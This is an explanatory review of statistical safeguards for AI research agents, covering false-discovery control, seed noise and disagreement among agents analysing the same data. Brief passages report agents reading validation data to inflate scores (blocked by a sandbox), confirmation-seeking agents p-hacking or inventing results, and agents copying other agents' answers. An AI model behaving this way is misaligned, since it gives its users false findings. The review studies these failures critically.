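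Removing POPPER's relevance checker raised the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses from 8% to 34%. POPPER's guarantee on false positives holds only if the main null hypothesis implies the null hypothesis of every test. When a test is irrelevant, its null can be false for reasons unrelated to the main hypothesis, and POPPER then counts the result as evidence for that hypothesis. The higher power without the checker is not a benefit, since a system that accepts hypotheses more readily will also accept more of the true ones.

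The checker's usefulness depends on how well it judges tests. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied by the main hypothesis, while human raters gave that rating to 77%. When POPPER used the same mathematics with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, its false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78%. In 128 failed runs, the most common problem was the agent misinterpreting a p-value (36%), followed by tests too weak to be conclusive (28%) and tests that the hypothesis did not imply (17%).

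These false-positive rates also don't measure errors caused by confounding. ZAP70 and the interleukin-2 genes could be active in the same tissues only because immune cells use both, without one regulating the other. The second ZAP70 test would then give a small p-value for a false hypothesis. Shuffling the columns destroys confounded associations along with causal ones, so a low error rate on shuffled data doesn't mean that POPPER can tell the two apart.

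Nine computational biologists, all with a doctorate or working towards one, also tried the interleukin-2 task. Their error rate and power were similar to POPPER's, although the sample was small. POPPER was almost ten times as fast.

That speed makes false discoveries a more pressing problem because, as Huang and colleagues make clear, POPPER controls the false-positive rate for each hypothesis, not the false discovery rate across many. If POPPER tested the 2,000 hypotheses from the earlier example with a 10% false-positive rate and 64% power, it would accept about 64 true ones and 190 false ones.

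### Agents that search for patterns

Madras and colleagues measured the false discovery rate of agents that look for patterns in another model's behaviour. They used five tasks, two with text and three with images. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find out when an image model draws too many cats of a certain colour.

Madras and colleagues compared five heuristic methods based on earlier work. The simplest is to ask the target model about its own behaviour. The most elaborate uses an investigator agent that chooses its queries as it goes and keeps a research log. None of the methods includes a significance test, so a pattern counts as found when the agent judges that it is present. The researchers then checked each finding with 100 new queries.

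The average false discovery rates of these methods ranged from about 0.4 to almost 1, and results varied widely between tasks. One method had a rate of only 0.08 in a version of the recipe task, while some others reached 1.00 elsewhere, meaning that essentially all their findings were false. The agents tended to report a general pattern after seeing a few striking examples.

To correct this, Madras and colleagues used half of the queries for the search and the other half to test what it had found. They converted the p-values to e-values and applied e-BH, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values. With $K$ hypotheses, e-BH finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value, $E_{[k]}$, satisfies

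$$\frac{k\,E_{[k]}}{K}\ge\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

and accepts the top $k$ findings. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the e-values are 60, 55, 30 and seven values below 10. The second-largest has to reach 100/2 = 50 and does, while the third has to reach 33 and doesn't, so two findings survive. Unlike the original procedure, e-BH works however the tests depend on each other.

This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target on average, although a few combinations of method and task stayed well above it. It also lost 36% of the true findings. Part of this loss comes from having to fix $K$ in advance. If the agent in the example had allowed for 40 hypotheses but tested only ten, every requirement would be four times as high and neither finding would meet them.

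DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. This is normally invalid, because the number can depend on the results. DISCO limits that dependence by stopping work on a hypothesis once its evidence reaches a set level or it has had a set number of rounds. In its main version, the agent choosing the next hypothesis sees only whether the earlier evidence was low, medium or high. With the same number of queries for each method, the average results per run were:

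| Method | Text: true findings | Text: false discovery rate | Images: true findings | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 1.0 | 0.93 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 0.27 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Step-by-step search with $K$ fixed in advance | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

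DISCO found more true patterns than the investigator agent, which used no correction, so controlling errors doesn't always mean finding fewer true patterns. Collecting evidence on specific hypotheses seems to be a better use of queries than looking for striking examples.

However, these agents could collect fresh data by sending the target model new queries, within their budget. An agent with a fixed table can't collect more data. If it tests a new idea on the rows that suggested it, its choice of test depends on the data (the "garden of forking paths" problem), and e-values don't correct for this.

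### Spending an error budget

e-BH gives its answer at the end of the search. When an agent has to decide on each hypothesis immediately, it can use an online method, which treats the tolerated error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back. Sargsyan uses a method called LORD, which sets the threshold for test $t$ at

$$\alpha_t=\gamma_t W_0+(\alpha-W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

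Here $\alpha$ is the target false discovery rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget, and $\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots$ are the positions of earlier discoveries. The weights $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$ shrink over time and sum to 1, so the agent never runs out of budget and recent discoveries count most.

In Sargsyan's illustration, an agent tries five ways to improve a model that classifies wines. The target is 0.05, the starting budget is 0.005, and the first weight is about 0.054. The first threshold is therefore 0.054 × 0.005 = 0.00027.

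| Test | Proposed improvement | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New kernel (how the model measures similarity) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | Rescaling the features | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | Tuning the penalty on complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | Selecting features | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The discovery in test 1 raises the next threshold about ninefold, and the failure in test 2 lowers it again. The second improvement would have passed at a threshold of 0.05 but fails here.

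Sargsyan also simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of which were true. A fixed threshold of 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41% and power of 64%, or about 128 true findings and 90 false ones. LORD gave a false discovery rate of 1.1% and power of 29%, or about 58 true findings and usually no more than one false one. LORD was stricter than it needed to be for a 5% target. Whether avoiding the false findings is worth missing more true ones depends on how much time and money it takes to follow up a false lead.

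### Enforcing the budget in software

An agent that corrects its own p-values might not count every test it ran. Sargsyan therefore takes the accounting out of its hands. A controlling program, written in the language Haskell, offers only one way to test a hypothesis, and that function always computes the threshold and updates the budget. The agent writes the code for each proposed improvement, but the program chooses the test data and runs the test. The guarantee depends on four conditions:

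- **Valid p-values.** When there is no effect, a p-value falls below any level $x$ with a probability of at most $x$.
- **No looking ahead.** Each threshold depends only on earlier results.
- **Independence.** When there is no effect, the p-value is independent of earlier decisions. Each hypothesis therefore gets its own share of the validation data, which nothing else uses.
- **No overspending.** The thresholds stay within the budget, even after the computer rounds its numbers.

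Sargsyan proved most of this in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer. The checked proof covers the full false discovery rate only when the thresholds don't depend on earlier discoveries. LORD's thresholds do depend on them, so for LORD the checked proof covers a slightly weaker measure, and Sargsyan relies on the published proof for the rest.

The condition on p-values is the hardest to guarantee, and no budget can make up for its failure. An earlier version of the system ran a t-test that treated overlapping portions of the data as independent. In simulations without any effect, this kind of test gave a significant result 37% of the time instead of 5%. On the wine data, it gave three of the five improvements p-values below 0.0001, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave those three improvements p-values of 0.125 or more, so none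 passed. At least one of them, rescaling the features, does help, but a fifth of a small validation set was too little data to show it. On a larger dataset, the system found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

Leaked validation data also makes the p-values invalid. If the agent's training code reads the validation file, the resulting model may be trained on the answers it will be tested on. It then makes few errors on them and beats the baseline with a tiny p-value, even if it would do no better on new data. LORD counts this as a discovery and raises the threshold for the next test.

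For a 2026 revision of the paper, Sargsyan checked whether a sandbox could prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs for each combination of dataset and prompt, and every prompt gave the location of the validation file. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to open it. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read the file. All of them failed in a sandbox without the file. The result shows that the sandbox works, but not how often agents would cheat without being told to.

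The controlling program doesn't yet run the agent's code inside this sandbox. The sandbox also can't hide a public dataset that the code could load from a software library. An agent could still compare its improvement with a weak baseline, as in the earlier example of unequal tuning.

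## Random seeds and noisy machine-learning experiments

When an agent trains machine-learning models, its experiments add noise to any already in the data. For example, it might train a model twice with the same data and settings and get scores of 80.2 and then 81.9. If it had changed a setting between runs, it could easily have mistaken the extra 1.7 points for an improvement.

### Where seed noise comes from

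The training program gives the model random starting values and shuffles the training examples, so two runs produce slightly different models. Testing adds more noise if the model samples its answers. Seed noise is the variation in the score that comes only from this randomness.

An agent can fix the seed to make a run repeatable, but luck still affects the result. If it compares two methods using only seed 42, it learns which one does better with that seed, and another seed might reverse the order.

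An agent's run-to-run variation is separate from seed noise. A research agent started twice on the same task may try different ideas and end up with different models. Seed noise would remain even if the agent made exactly the same choices both times. Researchers can measure seed noise by rerunning the finished training script with new seeds, but to measure the agent's variation they have to rerun the agent. The two overlap when the system being tested is itself an agent. A coding agent's benchmark score varies because the agent works differently each time, and for someone trying to improve the agent, this variation is noise in the test.

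### How often a noisy comparison picks the wrong method

Suppose method A is truly 1 point better than method B, and the score of each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With $n$ seeds per method, a true difference $\delta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that B has the higher average is

$$P(\text{wrong ranking})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The last column below shows how often the difference would also be significant at the 0.05 level, assuming the agent knows the standard deviation.

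| Seeds per method | Wrong ranking | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 7% |
| 5 | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 7% | 32% |
| 36 | 0.2% | 81% |

How many seeds the agent needs depends on what it will do with the answer. If it only has to pick a method, five seeds may be plenty, since a wrong choice loses only 1 point. It needs far more seeds to report that one method beats another.

### Why the best run looks too good

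Suppose the agent tries ten changes that make no difference. Their scores still vary by luck, and the best of the ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 will be about 2.5 above it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these are apparent gains of 2.3 and 3.8 points. If the agent reran the best one with a new seed, its score would on average fall back to the mean. This is post-hoc selection, which also causes the false findings that multiple-testing corrections are meant to control.

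A loop that keeps every apparent improvement accumulates these errors. Suppose an agent runs a baseline once, then tries 100 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. On average, it will keep about four of them, and its best score will be 3.8 points too high. The agent may also try to explain why those changes "worked" and use its explanations to choose what to try next.

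The inflated record can also make the agent reject real improvements. Once the record is 3.8 points too high, a change that truly improves on the baseline by 1 point has only about a 3% chance of beating it. The agent could avoid this by comparing each change with a new run of the current version. But with only one run of each, it would accept half of the changes that have no effect and 32% of those that make the model 1 point worse.

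### How large the noise is in practice

The standard deviation of 1.5 in these examples is realistic for coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They ran each model with two sets of tools and two levels of randomness in its word choice, ten times per combination. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8, with a median of 1.5.

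One of the two randomness levels was temperature 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). In theory this makes every run the same, but the noise was no smaller overall than at the other level. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the runs then diverge. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens before a small difference in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

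Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a 5-point improvement takes two. Most papers report one run, so some published gains of 2 or 3 points are probably luck. These numbers may differ for stronger agents, since scores can vary less between runs when an agent solves nearly every task.

Smaller tests are noisier. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained coding models and averaged each result over three random seeds. On all 500 issues, the standard deviations were between 0.3 and 2.0 points. They also trained models to specialise in a single code repository and compared each one with the larger model that had generated its training data (the teacher), using only the issues from that repository:

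| Repository | Issues | Specialised model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 51.2 ± 1.8 |
| Sympy | 75 | 51.1 ± 1.5 | 48.9 ± 3.1 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 37.1 ± 7.0 | 43.5 ± 0.6 |

Shen and colleagues say that the specialised models match or exceed their teacher on Django and Sympy. The results are consistent with matching the teacher, but with three seeds, leads of 1.0 and 2.2 points are too small to show that the models exceed it. The models' 4.7-point lead over SWE-smith, an earlier method of producing training data, is much harder to explain by noise.

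### When the researcher is an agent

In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents improve small language models. In each of five rounds, the agent collects training data for five subjects, trains the model, and then uses the resulting test scores to plan the next round. The final scores come from separate questions that the agent never sees. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised these scores by 2.3 points on average across three starting models.

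Wang and colleagues report how much the scores varied over three training seeds for one starting model, Qwen3-4B. These are Claude Code's results in the round with the best feedback scores. The 95% intervals are calculated here from the reported standard deviations, with the starting score treated as exact.

| Subject | Change in points | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | −4.4 | 1.7 | −8.6 to −0.1 |
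| Science | +1.4 | 2.7 | −5.2 to +8.0 |
| Medicine | +4.3 | 2.7 | −2.5 to +11.1 |
| Finance | 0.0 | 0.9 | −2.2 to +2.2 |
| Code | +6.9 | 2.0 | +2.0 to +11.8 |

The intervals are wide partly because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Only the gain in code and the loss in maths are clearly distinguishable from zero. The overall gain of 2.3 points is more reliable because it averages 15 results, and some of their errors cancel out. It isn't clear whether the agent also started afresh for each seed. If it did, the spread includes the agent's run-to-run variation.

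In seven of the nine combinations of agent and starting model, the best feedback score came before the last of the five rounds. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can't reliably keep improving a model, but chance would produce about the same result if all five rounds were equally good. The best score would then fall on an earlier round four times out of five, or in about seven of nine combinations.

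The scores on the unseen questions are better evidence. In those seven combinations, 24 of the 35 subject scores were lower in the last round than in the earlier one. Later rounds therefore probably did some harm.

The agents also had to return one model for all five subjects. Wang and colleagues estimate that this lowered scores by an average of 2.0 points per subject, compared with picking the best round separately for each subject. Noise could account for most of that difference. The best of five equally good rounds looks about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, which is 1.2 to 3.5 points if the standard deviation is between 1 and 3 points.

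### How one agent read a series of small gains

*ParetoRSI-Gym* also describes how one agent interpreted small gains. Claude Code with Opus 5 was improving Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, and kept notes on what it had learned. After the first round, the finance score was 4.0 points higher, and the agent credited long worked solutions to economics questions. It used more of them in the second round, saw a gain of 3.5 points, and called this a "second confirmation". After the third round, it recorded a 2.5-point gain as the "third straight finance gain".

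The finance test had 200 questions, so 2.5 points is five questions. The first two gains also appear to be measured from the same starting score of 19%. If that score was low by chance, both gains are overestimates. On this measure, the model scored 23% after the first round and 22.5% after the second, so it did not improve between the two rounds.

The published notes on finance include no error bars or discussion of whether a gain might be luck. The agent did record that 65 questions had improved by the second round and 38 had got worse, a split that chance alone would rarely produce. This suggests that the newly trained model really was better on those questions. It doesn't show that the worked solutions caused the improvement, or that the same data would help again with another seed.

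The agent had little opportunity to check its conclusion, because the benchmark fixed the training seed and allowed one training run per round. The conclusion may have been roughly right, since the agent's final Olmo models scored 2.2 points higher than the starting model on unseen finance questions, averaged over three seeds. But that gain is well below the 6-point gain the agent had seen on the feedback test by the third round. One case can't show how often agents treat small gains this way.

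### Changing the seed may not be enough

Human researchers also read trends into results from a single seed. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained an agent that operates websites on examples of the right action to correct its faults. With one seed, the share of correct actions rose from 47% to 82% as they added examples. When they repeated the experiment with new draws of data, the averages were 44%, 25% and 40%, and the trend disappeared.

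In an earlier draft, they had also concluded that training could not teach the agent to click a particular filter button, because it had failed in all 14 attempts. They later trained it with five seeds and tested it on new examples. The success rates were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

To find the source of the noise, researchers trained models on three separately collected batches of data, using eight seeds for each batch. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance on any task. On the hardest task, the choice of batch explained 48%, and much of the rest came from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed accounted for. Retesting a finished model gave the same result every time. An agent that only repeated the test would therefore have seen no noise, and one that only changed the seed would have missed the variation from the data.

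The average can also be misleading. On the hardest task, the runs formed two groups, with success rates of around 9% and 80%, and few runs were close to the average. Sahu and Pandey estimate that a single comparison in a setting this noisy would get the direction of a true 7.7-point gain wrong 33–44% of the time. This is an extreme case from a small study of mainly one model, and results vary much less on coding benchmarks with hundreds of tasks.

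### Measuring the noise first

An agent can avoid many of these mistakes if the software around it measures the noise and reruns the winners. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built such a system for spacecraft control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tunes a program that trains a small neural network to steer a spacecraft by imitating an optimal controller. In one problem, the spacecraft has to reach a target. In the other, it has to dock without entering a forbidden zone around the station. The system works as follows:

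1. It trains the network with fixed baseline settings on ten seeds and calculates the mean $\mu_0$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. The agent searches for better settings, running each idea once. If a score differs from the best so far by less than $\sigma$, the system labels it "within noise".
3. When the search ends, the system reruns the leading candidates on fresh seeds. This is reseeded verification.
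4. The system accepts a candidate only if its new mean $\mu_R$ beats the baseline by at least $2\sigma$ and every rerun meets the safety requirements. Lower scores are better in both problems, so the rule is $\mu_0-\mu_R\ge 2\sigma$.
5. It undoes the agent's edits one at a time to see which of them mattered.

Both results passed:

| | Reaching the target (metres off) | Docking (score) |
|---|---|---|
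| Baseline settings, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Agent's best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Accepted settings, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Gain over the baseline | 15.0$\sigma$ | 5.2$\sigma$ |

Almost any check would have accepted gains this large, so they provide little evidence of how well the rule catches false ones. The reruns helped more with choosing settings, and they changed the choice in both problems. In the docking problem, the best single run came from a small network that scored 0.33. Over ten fresh seeds, that network averaged 0.61, while a wider one averaged 0.38 and was used for the final result. Without the reruns, the agent would have chosen the worse network and reported a score that the network rarely achieves.

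The threshold of $2\sigma$ is very strict. With ten seeds each for the baseline and the candidate, the difference between their means has a standard error of only about $0.45\sigma$. The threshold would reject almost every useless change, but also many real improvements. In the earlier example, method A's 1-point advantage is $0.67\sigma$ and would pass about once in 700 attempts. Such a strict threshold may be sensible for a spacecraft, where a false gain could be dangerous, but research that advances through small gains would do better with more seeds and a threshold based on the standard error.

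The noise at the baseline settings can also differ greatly from the noise at other settings. In the docking problem, the standard deviation was 1.55 at the baseline but 0.07 for the accepted settings. The difference between the two leading networks was far smaller than the baseline noise, so the system could tell them apart only by rerunning both.

Jain and Linares report the number of experiments but not the computing hours or cost. The agent's search took 57 experiments for the first problem and 23 for docking. Ten baseline runs and ten reruns of each of the two leading candidates add 30 more, not counting the runs that test individual edits. For docking, the checks therefore took more runs than the search. This is probably practical for such small networks, but 30 extra training runs of a large language model would be very expensive. Rerunning only the leading candidates, as this system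 does, at least requires far fewer runs than repeating every experiment.

Each result also comes from a single run of the agent. The ten fresh seeds show that the chosen settings work reliably, but not whether the agent would find equally good settings if it searched again.

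## How far agents disagree when they analyse the same data

To find out how often agents reach different conclusions from the same data, Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets.

### Thousands of analyses of three datasets

The first dataset was the soccer table. The second came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and the agents tested whether the assistance made tasks take longer. The third was a long-running survey of American voters, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more TV news have policy positions that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the estimand for each question and used four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open-weight Qwen3 models.

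Each agent also received one of five personas, which were instructions about what attitude to take. A separate auditor, also running on Sonnet 4.5, then read the full record of each run and excluded runs with invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty.

| Persona | Instruction | Failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | None | 23% |
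| Positive | Assume that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the defensible analysis that supports it most | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, with maximum support as the overriding goal | 57% |

Of all runs, 3,303 (67%) passed the audit. Sonnet's own analyses failed least often, at 18%, compared with 48% for Qwen3 Coder's. Sonnet may be the better analyst, but as the auditor it could also have been lenient towards work that resembles its own.

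The runs that passed still disagreed widely. On the survey question, the estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents differed in how many covariates they included, which regression methods and standard errors they used, and how they combined the survey years. In the programming trial, they differed in how they treated zeros and modelled differences between developers. On the soccer data, they differed mainly in whether they used linear or logistic models and how they accounted for repeated players and referees. None of this spread is sampling variation, because all the agents had the same data.

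In every dataset, agents with the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than agents with the negative persona. The gap was 34 percentage points for the survey and 66 for the programming trial. Most of this gap came from telling agents to search for support, which amounts to an instruction to p-hack. The negative and positive personas only state a belief, and support for the hypothesis differed modestly between them. Excluding the runs that failed the audit reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

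### How one choice can account for nearly all the spread

Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. They described the experiment first in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* and later in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026). A nonstandard error is the spread in results between analysts, whereas a standard error measures the uncertainty within one analysis.

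The agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, answered six questions about how the market had changed. For each question, each agent chose a measure and estimated its average change in percent per year. The agents worked in isolation, because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' results. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates, in percentage points, and the share of the variance that the most important single choice explains.

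| Trend in | Middle half spans | Most important choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Realised spread (a trading cost) | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithm or original scale | 21% |
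| Quoted spread (buying price minus selling price) | 0.43 | Logarithm or original scale | 88% |

The agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Within each group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points, so nearly all the variance comes from the difference between the two groups. Both groups can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares times their price, and the price rose. All these estimates were statistically significant, so a reader could not tell from one agent's p-value that many others had found the opposite.

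A single analytic choice explains nearly all the variance in agents' estimates for only two of the six questions. For three of the others, the leading choice explains 21% or less. For market efficiency, one of these three, many agents measured autocorrelation, which is how far one price change predicts the next. The choice between absolute and signed values moved the median estimate from +1.6% to −0.6% a year, but most of the variance came from other sources.

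Agents running the same model also tended to choose the same measure. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The middle half of the Codex agents' volume estimates spanned only 1.69 points. Gao and Xiao note that other studies, including one by Cui and Alexander, found the same broad pattern of disagreement with different data and models.

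### Why peer review did not bring the agents together

In the second stage, two AI reviewers rated each report and criticised its methods, and the agents then revised their work. Although 42% of agents changed a measure, the spread changed by less than 11% on every question. On market efficiency, 39% moved towards the median and 43% away.

A review probably could not have settled whether to measure volume in shares or dollars. A reviewer can fairly object that counting shares ignores their price, or that counting dollars mixes trading activity with price changes. An agent that acted on either objection would move to the other group.

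In the third stage, the agents read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised again. Where they converged on one type of measure, the spread within that type fell by 80–99%. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the top reports used. But on volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these changes and conclude that the agents were mostly imitating the reports. Agreement between agents that have read each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A more careful review process might do better, since this one used simple prompts and a single round.

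### Splitting the variance into parts

Suppose eight agents estimate the difference in red-card rates between soccer players with darker and lighter skin. Between them, they use two language models and two prompts, and each agent decides whether to adjust for league. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Prompt | Adjusts for league? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | No | 5 |
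| A | Neutral | No | 7 |
| A | Seeks support | No | 8 |
| A | Seeks support | Yes | 4 |
| B | Neutral | Yes | 1 |
| B | Neutral | Yes | 3 |
| B | Seeks support | No | 8 |
| B | Seeks support | Yes | 4 |

The average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 44. The four runs that don't adjust for league average 7, and the four that do average 3. The share of the variance that this decision explains on its own is

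$$R^2=\frac{4(7-5)^2+4(3-5)^2}{44}=\frac{32}{44}=73\%.$$

The same calculation gives 18% for the model and 18% for the prompt. These shares add up to 109%, which is too much, because model A usually leaves out league and model B usually includes it. The model and the decision therefore explain some of the same variance. One way to avoid counting it twice is to add the factors to a regression one at a time and record how much each one adds:

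| Order | Model | Prompt | League decision | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt, decision | 18% | 18% | 55% | 9% |
| Decision, prompt, model | 0% | 18% | 73% | 9% |

Both rows are correct. The first shows how much would change if a user switched models. The second shows that the model affects the estimate only through how it tends to handle league, which makes that decision a mediator. A Shapley decomposition, which averages over all possible orders, attributes 9% to the model and 64% to the decision.

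The unexplained 9% includes the effects of any unrecorded decisions as well as chance, so its size depends on which decisions the researchers recorded.

### Finding decisions that nobody listed

Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to make that list from the analysts' code. It works in three main steps:

1. A language model divides each script into decisions and links each one to the lines of code that carry it out and to any mention in the report.
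2. It merges decisions that do the same thing under different names into one option. When in doubt, it keeps them apart.
3. It groups options into forks. Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script, leaving aside robustness checks. Averaging the two skin-tone ratings and using only the first rater's are rivals, while averaging the ratings and adjusting for league are not.

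Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE, in which a person reviews the doubtful cases, to 204 of the soccer analyses by Sonnet 4.5 agents and 19 scripts from the human teams. They found 3,946 decisions, which they reduced to 777 options in 317 forks. Most of these forks came up in only a few analyses. Only 17 were pivotal, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analysts were split on which option to choose. ForkSCOPE measures the split as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of the options, and a pivotal fork must score above 1.5. An even split between two options scores 2, and a 90–10 split scores 1.2.

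About 60% of the most common decision points had no counterpart in Bertran and colleagues' list. The missing ones included searching for specifications outside the submitted code and switching off all warnings. Some 7–9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, although this figure roughly doubled in one comparison that used a different model as the reader.

Balaji and colleagues then used 36 forks to explain the agents' verdicts on whether the data supported the hypothesis. The forks explained 49% of the variance in verdicts among the analyses used to fit the statistical model, but only 29% among held-out analyses. For the odds ratio, they explained 8% of the variance among held-out analyses. The most influential fork was how to calculate standard errors. This is plausible because standard errors can change whether a result is significant without changing the estimate.

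The soccer results are therefore much harder to explain than the trend in trading volume, even with a long list of decisions. But Miao and colleagues could predict quite well whether an estimate in the immigration data was positive or negative, using seven recorded types of choice. Given one positive and one negative estimate, their classifier ranked them correctly 92% of the time. How well choices explain results depends largely on whether a few of them have options that push estimates strongly in opposite directions. In the immigration data, the choice between using the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving had this effect.

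ForkSCOPE's own output also varies. Ten repeats of the grouping step on identical input produced from roughly 281 to 317 forks. However, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one full build reappeared in another. The influence scores show only associations, because the agents chose their own options and had different personas.

### Mapping the alternatives directly

Running 150 agents mostly rediscovers the same few choices. Gao and Xiao therefore propose a multiverse procedure in which one agent lists the choices and others check them. It starts from a published paper with its data and code:

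1. One agent reproduces the published estimate. Nothing else happens until this works.
2. A second agent lists the choices that the data allow, typically between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. An option must address the paper's claim, suit the research design and not duplicate another. This agent also chooses the significance test before anyone has seen a result.
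4. A fourth writes a program that runs the combinations of the most important options, usually 100 to 250 specifications.
5. A fifth checks the program and sends it back if it finds a serious error.
6. Two more compare the decisive choices with what the paper says about them and write the report.

Gao and Xiao tried this on ten papers from a leading management journal, whose identities they keep confidential. The median cost was $56 per paper. They count a conclusion as surviving a specification if the estimate has the published sign and is significant under the chosen test. These are five of the ten papers:

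| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Survives | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Significance depends on how the paper defines the outcome |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | Standard errors did not match the level at which treatment was assigned |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Comparison group included units that had already been treated |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | No specification passed a test based on the random assignment |
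| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Nearly all surviving specifications also found an "effect" before the treatment |

In nine of the ten papers, most specifications kept the sign of the main result, but most also kept its significance in only two. The survival rate isn't enough on its own. In Paper J, 90 of the 91 surviving specifications failed the check for an effect before treatment, so many of them probably share the same bias. A low rate can also mean that the dataset is too small. The method also counts near-duplicate specifications as separate results.

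The set of alternative analyses also depends on which model proposes it. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For Paper H, it chose a different significance test and found that 38% of specifications survived instead of none. For Paper I, it left out an adjustment for existing trends, and 46% survived instead of 10%. The survival rate is best read as a result for one model's set of alternatives, and combining the options proposed by several models would make that set more complete.

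### What does disagreement mean?

Agents may disagree because the question is underspecified, because some of them made mistakes, or because the evidence leaves real room for doubt.

The volume question didn't specify shares or dollars, and doing so would have removed most of the spread. Missing details in a publication can also make agents disagree. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Codex and Claude Code each tried 20 times to reproduce published survey results. The publication didn't explain, for example, how to treat the income code 999,996, which meant "no answer". Because of gaps like this, the agents' samples differed by up to about 1,000 people. The original authors' code would have settled the main ambiguities.

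Researchers can test whether agents disagree because the task is loosely specified by specifying it more precisely and checking whether the spread of estimates shrinks. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's documented soccer analysis and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's result, so the choices the team had left unstated mattered little.

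Mistakes can look like reasonable disagreement. Zhang and Branson found that most of their agents' errors appeared as differences between repeated runs, and that only a small group of tasks was consistently difficult. Rerunning an agent is therefore a useful way to find errors, but an agent can also make the same mistake every time. In *NIBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 assessed one brain-imaging claim in three runs and wrongly judged it to be supported each time. In one run, it noted that 94% of its alternative analyses were significant and gave this more weight than an interval that included zero. Those analyses all used the same participants, so their agreement added much less evidence than the agent assumed.

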